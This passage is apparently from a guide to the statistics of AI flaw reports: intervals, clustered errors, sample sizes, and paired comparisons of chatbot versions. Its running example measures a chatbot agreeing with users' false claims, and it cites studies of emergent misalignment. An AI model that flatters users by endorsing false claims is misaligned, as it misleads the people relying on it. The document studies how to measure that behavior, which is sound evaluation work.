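The table of intervals above gives a higher limit, 7.1%, for the same 50 clean outputs because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The shortcut for that limit is about 3.7/n. Either limit is legitimate, but a report should state which one it uses.

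The rule of three is useful for judging a developer's reply as well as a researcher's claim. Suppose an engineer receives a report of dangerous medical advice, tries ten similar questions, gets ten harmless answers and closes the report as not reproducible. Ten harmless answers are compatible with any rate of dangerous advice up to about 26%. The engineer would need about 300 harmless answers to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A researcher needs the same numbers to find a rare behavior. If a chatbot misbehaves 1% of the time, it takes 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

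### Sample sizes

The table below gives the full width of a 95% Wilson interval in percentage points, averaged over the numbers of failures that a study of each size might find.

| Outputs | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 20% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.4 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| 300 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
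| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

Four failures in 20 outputs give a measured rate of 20%, with an interval from 8% to 42%. With 60 failures in 300 outputs, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 16% and 25%, which is precise enough for most discussions with a developer.

Each equal gain in precision takes more outputs than the last. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, so halving the interval's width takes about four times as many. At a true rate of 20%, going from 100 outputs to 300 narrows the interval by about 6 points, while the next 700 outputs narrow it by only 4 more.

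The intervals for rare behaviors are wide relative to the rates themselves, even when they span only a percentage point or so. Ten failures in 1,000 outputs give an interval from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the upper end is more than three times the lower. Rare failures matter when millions of people use a product, and this interval allows for anywhere from 5,000 to 18,000 bad answers per million relevant conversations.

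A researcher planning a study can solve the usual margin-of-error formula for the number of outputs needed, which is roughly 3.84 × p(1 − p)/E² for a margin of E on each side of a rate near p. A margin of 5 points requires about 250 outputs if the rate is near 20% and about 385 if it is near 50%. A margin of half a point around a 1% rate requires about 1,500. The researcher has to guess p, perhaps from a small pilot, or use 50%, which gives the largest number of outputs.

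Some claims need far fewer outputs because the rate only has to be clearly above a stated limit. In Cattell and colleagues' sample statement for a malware detector, the limit is missing 10% of malicious files. If the detector misses 5 of 20 malicious files, or 25%, the result is borderline, because the Wilson interval starts at 11%, just above the limit, but the exact interval starts at 9%. If it misses 10 of 40, the exact interval starts at 13%, and the developer can no longer attribute the excess to chance.

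These figures apply to a single rate estimated from independent outputs. Groups of similar prompts and comparisons with a measured baseline usually require more outputs.

### A rate of what?

An interval describes uncertainty about the prompts a researcher could have drawn but didn't, so it is meaningful only if the prompts were drawn from a larger collection. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. For a published benchmark, this is mostly a convenient assumption. A flaw report needs to describe the collection, because people will read the rate as a claim about how the product behaves.

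Two researchers might measure how often the same chatbot agrees with false claims. One takes claims at random from a list of popular misconceptions and finds 10%. The other uses false claims about obscure medieval treaties and finds 45%. Both may have done everything correctly, and their confidence intervals don't overlap because they measured different things. If either researcher leaves out the source of the claims, the developer can't interpret the number.

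The worst prompts for estimating a rate are those a researcher kept because the model failed on them. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of endorsing each of 900 false claims and a 50% chance of endorsing each of another 100. Its average rate across all 1,000 claims is 5.9%. A researcher who tries each claim once will see about 59 failures, about 50 of them from the group of 100. If the researcher reruns only those 59 prompts, the chatbot will fail on about 25, and the measured rate will be about 42%.

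The Wilson interval for 25 failures in 59 is 31% to 55%, well above 5.9%. A larger search with the same selection would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The researcher had a good estimate before discarding any outputs, since 59 failures in the original 1,000 give an interval of 4.6% to 7.5%.

Failing prompts are still worth sending because they show the developer what the behavior looks like and where to look for a cause. But rerunning them can make a fix look more effective than it is. In this example, failures fall from 59 to about 25 on the second run even though nobody changed the model. A developer who had adjusted something between runs might easily conclude that the adjustment had removed more than half of the problem.

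A report should also state the model's settings, because they can change the rate. Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to make a model's answers less variable, but Miller advises against this unless they want to study the lower setting itself. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, it gets two-thirds of the answers right on average. At temperature 0, it always gives its most likely answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above half, and its score rises to three-quarters. Lowering the temperature could likewise raise or lower the rate of an unwanted behavior, so the reported rate could differ from the one ordinary users encounter.

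Outside researchers usually can't draw a random sample of real conversations, because only the developer has the logs. But they can describe how they collected their outputs precisely enough for the developer to estimate how often the behavior occurs in real conversations. If a researcher reports that a model agreed with 30% of false claims drawn at random from a published list of misconceptions, and the developer finds that users state such misconceptions in 1 of every 200 conversations, the behavior would affect roughly 0.15% of all conversations. This assumes that users word their claims much as the researcher did, which the developer can also check against the logs.

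## When do many outputs count as only a few observations?

A researcher reports that a chatbot agreed with users' false claims in 300 of 1,000 outputs. The Wilson interval for that result is 27% to 33%. The researcher wrote only ten questions, each containing one false claim, then paraphrased each question ten ways and ran each paraphrase ten times. The 1,000 outputs are therefore not independent, and the interval, which is calculated as if they were, makes the result look more precise than it is.

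In the extreme case, the chatbot always agrees with three of the ten claims and always corrects the other seven, however the user words them. After the first output for each claim, the other 990 outputs add no information. The Wilson interval for 3 in 10 is 11% to 60%.

Real chatbots are less rigid, but outputs from one question still share its topic, its difficulty and the plausibility of its false claim. If a chatbot agrees in one run that Napoleon was unusually short, it will probably agree in the next. A new question, drawn separately from the same list of misconceptions, has its own topic and plausibility. The question is therefore the independent unit, and its outputs form a cluster.

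Researchers often have far more outputs than questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies how training a model on narrow harmful material can make it misbehave more widely. One of its tests has 5,200 graded outputs from 8 distinct questions, and another has 2,100 from 83. The paper calculates nearly all its error estimates by question. Treating the outputs as independent would narrow the interval without changing the measured rate, so a reader could hardly spot the mistake from the result. In one analysis, the paper counts 195 prompts separately, although they come from 75 questions. That analysis concludes that any effect is negligibly small, but the paper acknowledges that this conclusion does not hold when the prompts are grouped by question.

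Studies in this field often use few questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that many studies of the same phenomenon test models on about 50 questions, and some use fewer than 10.

### The clustered standard error

Miller recommends a standard error that the social sciences developed for grouped data. For each question, the researcher adds up how far its outputs lie above or below the overall rate and squares the total. The researcher then adds the squares for all the questions, takes the square root and divides by the number of outputs:

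SE(clustered) = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Here s_ic is 1 if output i from question c shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, s̄ is the overall rate, and n is the number of outputs. If outputs from the same question are unrelated, their deviations from s̄ mostly cancel before the sum is squared, and the result is close to the usual standard error. If they tend to match, the deviations add up and the result is larger.

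Suppose the chatbot's agreement rates on the ten questions were 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 50%, 75% and 85%, which average 30%. The last question has 85 agreements in 100 outputs, 55 more than the 30 expected from the average rate, and 55 squared is 3,025. The squared differences for all ten questions add up to 8,550. The square root of that is 92.5, and dividing by the total of 1,000 outputs gives a clustered standard error of 9.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from the usual formula.

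Even 9.2 points is probably too low, because this method tends to underestimate the error when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters. A common correction for having few clusters raises the error here to 9.7 points and replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.26. The interval becomes 8% to 52%, compared with the 27% to 33% that the researcher reported.

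The formula makes no assumption about which outputs within a question are most alike. Ten runs of one paraphrase may resemble each other more than they resemble runs of other paraphrases, but the researcher can still group all outputs by question without adjusting separately for paraphrases.

Miller calculated both the usual and the clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

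### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians describe this loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per cluster. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the outputs in a cluster are. It is 0 if outputs from the same question are no more alike than outputs from different questions, and 1 if outputs from the same question are always identical. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would give an equally precise estimate.

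In the ten-question example, ρ is about 0.40. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.40, or 40.6, and the effective sample size is 1,000/40.6, or about 25. With only ten outputs per question, 100 in all, the effective sample size would have been about 22, so the other 900 outputs added only as much information as about three independent ones.

More outputs per question could not have helped much, because each question can contribute the equivalent of at most 1/ρ independent outputs, which here is 2.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar ceiling when models rated the same items repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by one model typically gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

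A small ρ still matters if the clusters are large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that with ρ at 0.1, clusters of 10 prompts nearly halve the effective sample size, and clusters of 25 cut it to 29% of the nominal size. Kaur wants safety reports to state the number of outputs per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size, but warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A model that represents the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial, is better.

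A researcher who has kept only the overall rate can substitute a Wilson interval that uses the number of questions as the sample size. This is cautious because it assumes the worst case, in which ρ is 1. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does this for a test with 670 outputs from 52 questions.

A report should also count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published about its Claude 2 model. Anthropic ran 328 harmful prompts five times each and found four prompts that produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users receive responses, but the share of bad responses can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't say how many of the 1,640 were bad.

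### A hundred problems from ten templates

The ten-question report is invented, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the same effect on real results. The main test used GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its grade-school mathematics problems, generated from templates by changing details. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the variants, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much the model's score varied from one set to the next.

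| 100 problems drawn as | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Share of nominal 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 1 variant | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 templates × 2 variants | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates × 5 variants | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates × 10 variants | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, even though the score had become more than three times as variable. With ten templates, a 95% interval contained the true value about half the time.

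Resampling whole templates from the same 100 problems, a common alternative to the clustered standard error, raised this to 85%. With only ten templates, the method has few units to resample. It did much worse on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks came from two projects, 53% of its intervals contained the true score. When they all came from one project, none did, because a sample from one project contains no information about how much projects differ.

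Qiu therefore takes that information from outside the main study. The researcher first labels each prompt's source, such as its template or original question, and fixes the mix of subjects and difficulty levels. The researcher then estimates ρ from earlier results on the same test or from a pilot with several prompts from each of at least 15 sources, none of which may appear in the main study. The researcher uses ρ to predict the precision of each possible design and picks one that is precise enough. Afterwards, the researcher widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect.

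In the mathematics test, the pilot gave a ρ of 0.74, so the interval for ten templates of ten variants should be about 2.8 times as wide (√(1 + 9 × 0.74)). Widening the intervals this way raised the share that were correct from 54% to 93% on problems outside the pilot. To keep the standard deviation below 4 points, a researcher would need about 50 templates with two variants each. With 20 templates, going from five variants to ten would lower the standard deviation by just 2%.

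The textbook design effect was less accurate for comparing designs in advance. It predicted that the score would be 2.8 times as variable with ten templates as with 100, but the measured figure was 3.5. The 100-template draws used a large share of the available templates, including 30 of the 40 at one difficulty level, so their scores varied less by chance. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was also 3.5. The same correction applies when someone draws most of the questions on a short published list.

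The recipe has several weaknesses:

- It failed for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Only 76% of the widened intervals contained the true score with ten templates. A flaw report that counts a question as a failure if the chatbot agrees at least once in 16 runs could have the same problem.
- Small pilots are unreliable. With six source questions, the predicted increase in variability was anywhere from 38% too low to 20% too high.
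- Qiu didn't show that a ρ measured on one model applies to another. On SWE-bench, it ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the submitted systems.
- A good fit doesn't prove that shared sources are the cause. The formula also fitted a set of mathematics problems with no source labels, which Qiu had grouped by subject and difficulty. Fixing the mix of groups removed the problem.

All of this evidence concerns correct answers in mathematics and programming. For agreement with false claims, ρ could be quite different, so a researcher should measure it rather than assume it is 0.74. The mathematics pilot also took more model calls than a single 100-problem test, so a pilot like it is worthwhile mainly for someone who plans to test repeatedly.

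### More prompts or more runs per prompt?

Miller works out how much repeated runs can help in a simple case. Suppose a chatbot's chance of agreeing with a false claim varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Call this chance x. Two sources of variance affect the measured rate:

- The prompts differ. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so the variance of x is 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12.
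- The outputs for one prompt differ. A yes-or-no result with chance x has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6.

With one run per prompt, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6, or 1/4. With K runs per prompt, the 1/6 shrinks to 1/(6K) and the 1/12 stays the same, so the new total is (1 + 2/K)/3 of the old one. Two runs therefore cut the variance by a third, four runs by half and six runs by five-ninths. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds, because the differences between prompts would remain.

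Those savings assume that the extra runs are added to the original ones. If the total number of outputs is fixed, every repeated run replaces a new prompt, so one run per prompt always gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. Two runs on each of 500 prompts, for example, give a variance a third higher than one run on each of 1,000.

The table below shows what the researcher with the ten false claims could have done with the same 1,000 outputs, assuming an overall rate of 30% and a ρ of 0.40.

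| Questions × outputs per question | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 25 | 9.2 |
| 50 × 20 | 116 | 4.2 |
| 200 × 5 | 385 | 2.3 |
| 500 × 2 | 714 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few hundred questions. Many researchers can realistically write 200 good questions but may not be able to write 1,000, while repeated runs take only computing time. Some repetition is also useful because a researcher needs at least two outputs from some questions to estimate ρ, and a developer may want to know how reliably a particular prompt triggers the behavior.

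*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared plans for allocating model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One plan repeated every call three times. Another added new questions until the pool ran out, then added new wordings. With the same number of calls, the repeating plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the other plan's. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in that test, and wording for less than 3%.

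Wording that all the prompts share can still be a problem. If every question starts with "As a nurse, I know that", that phrase may raise or lower the measured rate, and Messing points out that adding questions does not reduce this kind of error. Varying the opening across questions can reduce it without any extra outputs.

In apparent contrast, Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, for many pairs of models, noise in the models' answers ("prediction noise") was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions ("data noise"). On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers, so averaging several runs made comparisons much more precise.

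But Wang compared models that answered the same questions, which cancels much of the difference between easy and hard ones, and the published tests had a fixed number of questions. This differs from estimating one model's rate when the researcher can write more questions. Wang also used only tests of correctness and did not adjust for clusters.

The right interval also depends on what the researcher concludes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If the researcher concludes only that the chatbot agrees with *these ten* false claims 30% of the time, the 1,000 outputs are good evidence. If wording makes no difference, the interval is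 about 28% to 32%, slightly narrower than the one in the original report. A conclusion about users' false claims in general, which is nearly always what a developer cares about, needs the interval of 8% to 52%.

Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates the variance between questions and the variance between repeated answers to the same question together. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On a task about reading tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, the questions were more alike and the answers to each one varied more, so extra runs would help more there. Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages do, but they require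 more assumptions about the data.

Official guidance for outside testers contains less about this choice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises them to balance the number of test items and trials against their budget, but it excludes from its scope tests of how likely models are to behave in certain ways.

### Why temperature zero is no remedy

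Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely answer, moves the noise from differences between runs to differences between prompts. Repeated runs of the same prompts can't reduce that noise, and the setting may also change the rate of the behavior being measured.

In Miller's example, the chance of agreement is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. At temperature 0, a chatbot that answers in one word always agrees if its chance was above half and never agrees if it was below. Half the prompts then have a rate of 1 and half a rate of 0, so the variance between prompts rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run at the normal temperature. Lowering the temperature has therefore gained the researcher no precision, and averaging runs can no longer improve it. Wang found much the same in data from CRUXEval, a programming test. The total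 noise was similar at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from the answers at 0.8.

Temperature 0 can also distort the effect of an update on individual prompts. If the chance of agreeing with a claim rises from 45% to 55%, the recorded result changes from never agreeing to always agreeing, while a larger rise from 5% to 45% doesn't change it at all.

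As Larsen found, results can still vary between runs at temperature 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, adds that the rounding differences depend on how many other requests the server is processing, and that a long chain of reasoning can magnify them. *M-GATE* still uses temperature 0 where possible because it greatly reduces the variation between runs.

Results can still vary between runs at low temperatures above zero. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), a study of AI agents in commerce, the four largest effects from single runs at temperature 0.2 averaged +229 on its welfare measure. After three new runs of each case, the average fell to +38, with an interval that included zero. Some of that drop was to be expected because the study picked the largest effects to rerun, but the new runs also varied a lot among themselves.

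Users can't always choose a model's temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users cannot set it for GPT-5, and *M-GATE* found that some reasoning models reject a temperature of 0. An outside researcher who wants a rate that applies to ordinary users should keep the product's normal settings even when they can be changed, and use the available outputs to cover more questions.

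## How is a shift shown against a baseline?

A report of a shift needs a baseline as well as a rate, because a chatbot that agrees with 30% of users' false claims may always have done so. The choice of baseline limits what the comparison can prove.

### Four possible baselines

The most direct baseline for an updated model is the version it replaced. If both versions answer the same prompts under the same settings, a clear difference shows that behavior changed. The cause may still be uncertain, because a developer can change the model, its hidden instructions and its filters in one release. The evidence is weaker if the old version is gone and the researcher has only its saved answers, because other conditions may have changed since then. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that one unmodified model's rates differed by up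 to about 3 percentage points between servers.

Another company's model is a useful baseline for a problem that isn't new. If one chatbot agrees with 30% of a set of false claims and a comparable one agrees with 10%, the higher rate is avoidable. But the comparison is not evidence that an update changed anything, and the two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they agree.

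A developer's published figure is a poor baseline for measuring a shift, though it can help show that a product doesn't match its documentation. The case study in *evalci* compares nine models' scores on MMLU. Only the total scores were public, so the analysis couldn't compare the models' answers question by question. The published table also didn't show whether all the scores came from the same test setup. If a developer reports 20% agreement and an outsider measures 30%, the gap could come from differences in the prompts, the hidden instructions or the definition of agreement.

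The fourth baseline is the same prompt with one detail changed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 17 models the same prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English, so any consistent difference had to come from the language. In a test of false claims, the detail could be whether the user asks if Napoleon was unusually short or insists that he was. A chatbot that accepts the claim only when the user insists is deferring to the user, while one that accepts it either way probably has its facts wrong.

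Comparing an insistent wording with a neutral one is the best of the four methods for finding a cause, but it can't show that the behavior is new. To show that, the researcher can test both wordings on the chatbot before and after the update. If agreement with the insistent wording rose from 20% to 30% while agreement with the neutral wording stayed at 12%, the update probably made the chatbot more deferential rather than less well informed.

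### The same 200 prompts for both versions

Suppose a researcher puts 200 false claims, each on a different topic, to the old and new versions of a chatbot, once each. The old version agrees with 40 and the new one with 60. Because both versions answered the same prompts, the researcher can sort the prompts by what each version did:

| | New version agreed | New version corrected the user | Total |
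|---|---|---|---|
| Old version agreed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Old version corrected the user | 28 | 132 | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The versions behaved the same way on 164 of the 200 prompts. On the other 36, the response switched to agreement 28 times and away from it 8 times, so the shift toward agreement is (28 − 8)/200, or 10 percentage points.

If the update had not changed the overall rate, each flip would have been equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses this idea. In 36 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 is 0.0012, which is the exact p-value. A common shortcut is to calculate (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Values above 3.84 correspond to p-values below 0.05, and here the result is 400/36, or 11.1.

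The standard error of the paired shift is

SE(paired) = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

For the 200 prompts, that is √((0.18 − 0.01)/200), or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval is 4.3 to 15.7 points.

If the researcher had instead given each version its own 200 claims, the two rates would have been independent, with this standard error:

SE(unpaired) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With rates of 20% and 30%, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points. The estimated shift is still 10 points, but the 95% confidence interval widens to between 1.6 and 18.4 points, and the p-value rises to about 0.02.

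Pairing helps because some false claims are more tempting than others, and giving both versions the same claims prevents one from getting more of the tempting ones by chance. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the answers rise and fall together. Here the variances are 0.16 and 0.21 and the covariance is 0.10, which leaves 0.17 instead of 0.37. If the two versions' answers had been unrelated, about 76 prompts would have flipped instead of 36, and pairing would not have reduced the variance.

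*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for classifying documents, calls an unpaired test of paired results "both invalid and less powerful". This mistake tends to hide real changes. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) estimate that it would make the uncertainty look about 2.2 times too large in typical comparisons between a model and its compressed copy.

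The exact version of McNemar's test is conservative. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2% when the nominal rate was 5%. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those scenarios. In one cancer study, 16 patients gained a complete response to treatment and 6 lost one. The exact p-value is 0.0525 and the mid-p value is 0.0347, so only the second is below 0.05. For the chatbot, the values are 0.0012 and 0.0008, so the choice makes no difference. When the result might be borderline, the researcher should choose the test before seeing the data. They should also decide in advance whether to use a one-sided test, as Kübler and colleagues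 do, because it halves the p-value and is fair only if the researcher predicted the direction of the change.

A developer who reads only "20% before, 30% after, 200 prompts" can't calculate the paired interval, because those figures don't show how many prompts flipped. Medical papers often have this problem. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) examined 20 studies described as matched in pairs, and only 9 had correctly calculated and reported an interval. The paper shows how to recover the missing counts from the p-value, but a flaw report can include the four counts in the table above.

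### Flips that happen without an update

Many of the 28 new agreements may well be ordinary variation between runs. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same command at temperature 0, 1.3% of its answers flipped between right and wrong, and supposedly harmless changes of hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The share can be much larger at higher temperatures. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified model twice at temperature 0.7 on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, and 9 of its answers flipped between right and wrong.

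But random variation around an unchanged rate produces about as many flips in one direction as in the other. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. Relative to the original model, 8.7% of answers flipped in the first version and 9.0% in the second. The first showed no loss of accuracy, while the second lost 0.8 points (p = 0.00002) because noticeably more of its flips were from right to wrong. A reporter who sends the 28 new agreements without the 8 new corrections therefore leaves out evidence needed to judge whether the rate changed.

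### How many prompts does a comparison need?

To have 80% power to detect a rise from 20% to 30%, an unpaired study needs this many prompts per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here d is the shift, 0.10. The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. The result is 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290 prompts for each version.

For a paired study, the required number depends on f, the share of prompts expected to flip. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a comparison of two questionnaires for cancer patients in Nairobi, used the standard formula for McNemar's test:

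n = [1.96√f + 0.84√(f − d²)]² / d²

If f is 0.18, as in the example, the paired study needs about 140 prompts. Both versions answer every prompt, so it takes 280 outputs in total, compared with 580 for the unpaired study. With the 200 prompts the researcher used, power is about 92% for the paired design and 64% for the unpaired one.

The researcher has to guess f in advance, preferably from a pilot. If 30% of prompts flipped instead of 18%, detecting a 10-point shift would take about 230 prompts. Rare behaviors require far more prompts. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each model. These figures apply only if the prompts are unrelated. If some are paraphrases of others, the researcher has to group the differences by question, as with a single rate.

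Repeated runs can help when prompts are scarce. Miller gives a more general formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / d²

Here ω² is the variance of the true shift from prompt to prompt, σ² is each version's variance between runs, and K is the number of runs per prompt. The minimum detectable shift is the smallest shift a study would detect with 80% power. In Miller's example with 198 prompts, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers it from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller sets ω² at 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, so the correct figures are about 12.9 and 6.8. Miller also advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, but the calculation behind that advice contains the same error and should have given about 730.

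On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison of two models near 50% accuracy needs a gap of 11 points to reach a p-value below 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. But if the researcher can write more prompts, running each new prompt once is a better use of a fixed number of outputs than repeating the same prompts.

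Kübler and colleagues also suggest shortening the test by dropping prompts that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times on a large test and found that nearly half the questions always got the same result. Dropping those questions removes little evidence about whether a change occurred, but it makes the change look larger than it was across the full set. If the researcher in the example had left out 100 of the 164 prompts that didn't flip, the p-value would have been the same, but the measured shift would have doubled to 20 points.

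### Points, ratios and odds ratios

The rise from 20% to 30% is a rise of 10 percentage points, and also a ratio of 1.5, or "50% more agreement". It can be an odds ratio too. The odds of agreement went from 40 to 160 up to 60 to 140, which multiplies them by 1.7. These measures can rank the same changes very differently:

| Change in rate | Points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
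| 2% to 6% | 4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 2.1 |

Percentage points are the easiest to convert into counts. A rise of ten points means 100 more agreements per 1,000 such claims, while a ratio of 1.5 could mean 100 more or only one more, depending on the starting rate. A ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. The same shift that raised agreement by 50% reduced corrections by only 12.5%, from 160 to 140.

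Odds ratios are useful near 0% or 100%, where a rate can move only a few percentage points before reaching the limit. The audit of document sorting used the logarithm of the odds because accuracy on one of its test sets was already about 20 points higher than on the other, leaving less room for an increase. But odds ratios are hard to interpret, and *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* warns that readers who misunderstand them can overstate an effect.

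Paired studies often use another odds ratio, the number of flips in one direction divided by the number in the other. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses it to compare models' performance on the same 164 programming problems under different instructions. For the chatbot, this ratio is 28/8, or 3.5. A reader could take "odds ratio 3.5" to mean that the new version agrees three and a half times as often, when it agrees one and a half times as often.

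The CONSORT guidelines for reporting medical trials recommend giving both an absolute and a relative measure for every yes-or-no outcome. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a version of those guidelines, explains that relative measures tend to carry over better to groups with different starting rates, but can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials report both. A flaw report can give both in one sentence, such as "Agreement rose from 20% to 30%, a rise of 10 points (95% interval 4.3 to 15.7) or a ratio of 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9)."

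### Is the shift large enough to matter?

*FutureBench* (2026) measures how often models adopt a false answer from a passage they are given. With one change to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 adopted 22 false answers it had previously avoided and avoided 5 it had previously adopted. This shift is real (p = 0.002) but small, a rise of 1.9 points over 902 items. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed cases with one prompt and 18 of 20 with another. That difference is 15 points, but its p-value is 0.38 and its interval runs from −7 to +37 points, so it could reflect a large improvement, no change or a modest decline.

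To decide whether a shift matters, people have to agree on the smallest change they would care about. Medicine calls this the minimal clinically important difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain marked on a 100-millimeter line, where patients start to feel "slightly better" at a difference of about 9 millimeters. Researchers found that threshold by asking patients. For a model's agreement with false claims, an outside researcher could base the threshold on the number of users affected and the harm a typical agreement causes.

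It is best to choose the threshold before collecting data, because it also determines the sample size. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that medical researchers state the difference they designed the trial to detect and the rate they expected in each group. If the chatbot's developer and the researcher had agreed on a threshold of 5 points, the 200-prompt study would have shown that agreement rose, but fallen just short of showing that it rose by that much, because the interval starts at 4.3.

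A claim that nothing changed requires the same threshold. Suppose the developer releases a fix and reports that agreement is back to normal. The researcher reruns the 200 prompts and gets 42 agreements, compared with 40 from the original version. Between the two versions, 14 prompts flipped to agreement and 12 flipped away. The p-value is 0.85, but that alone doesn't establish that the fix worked.

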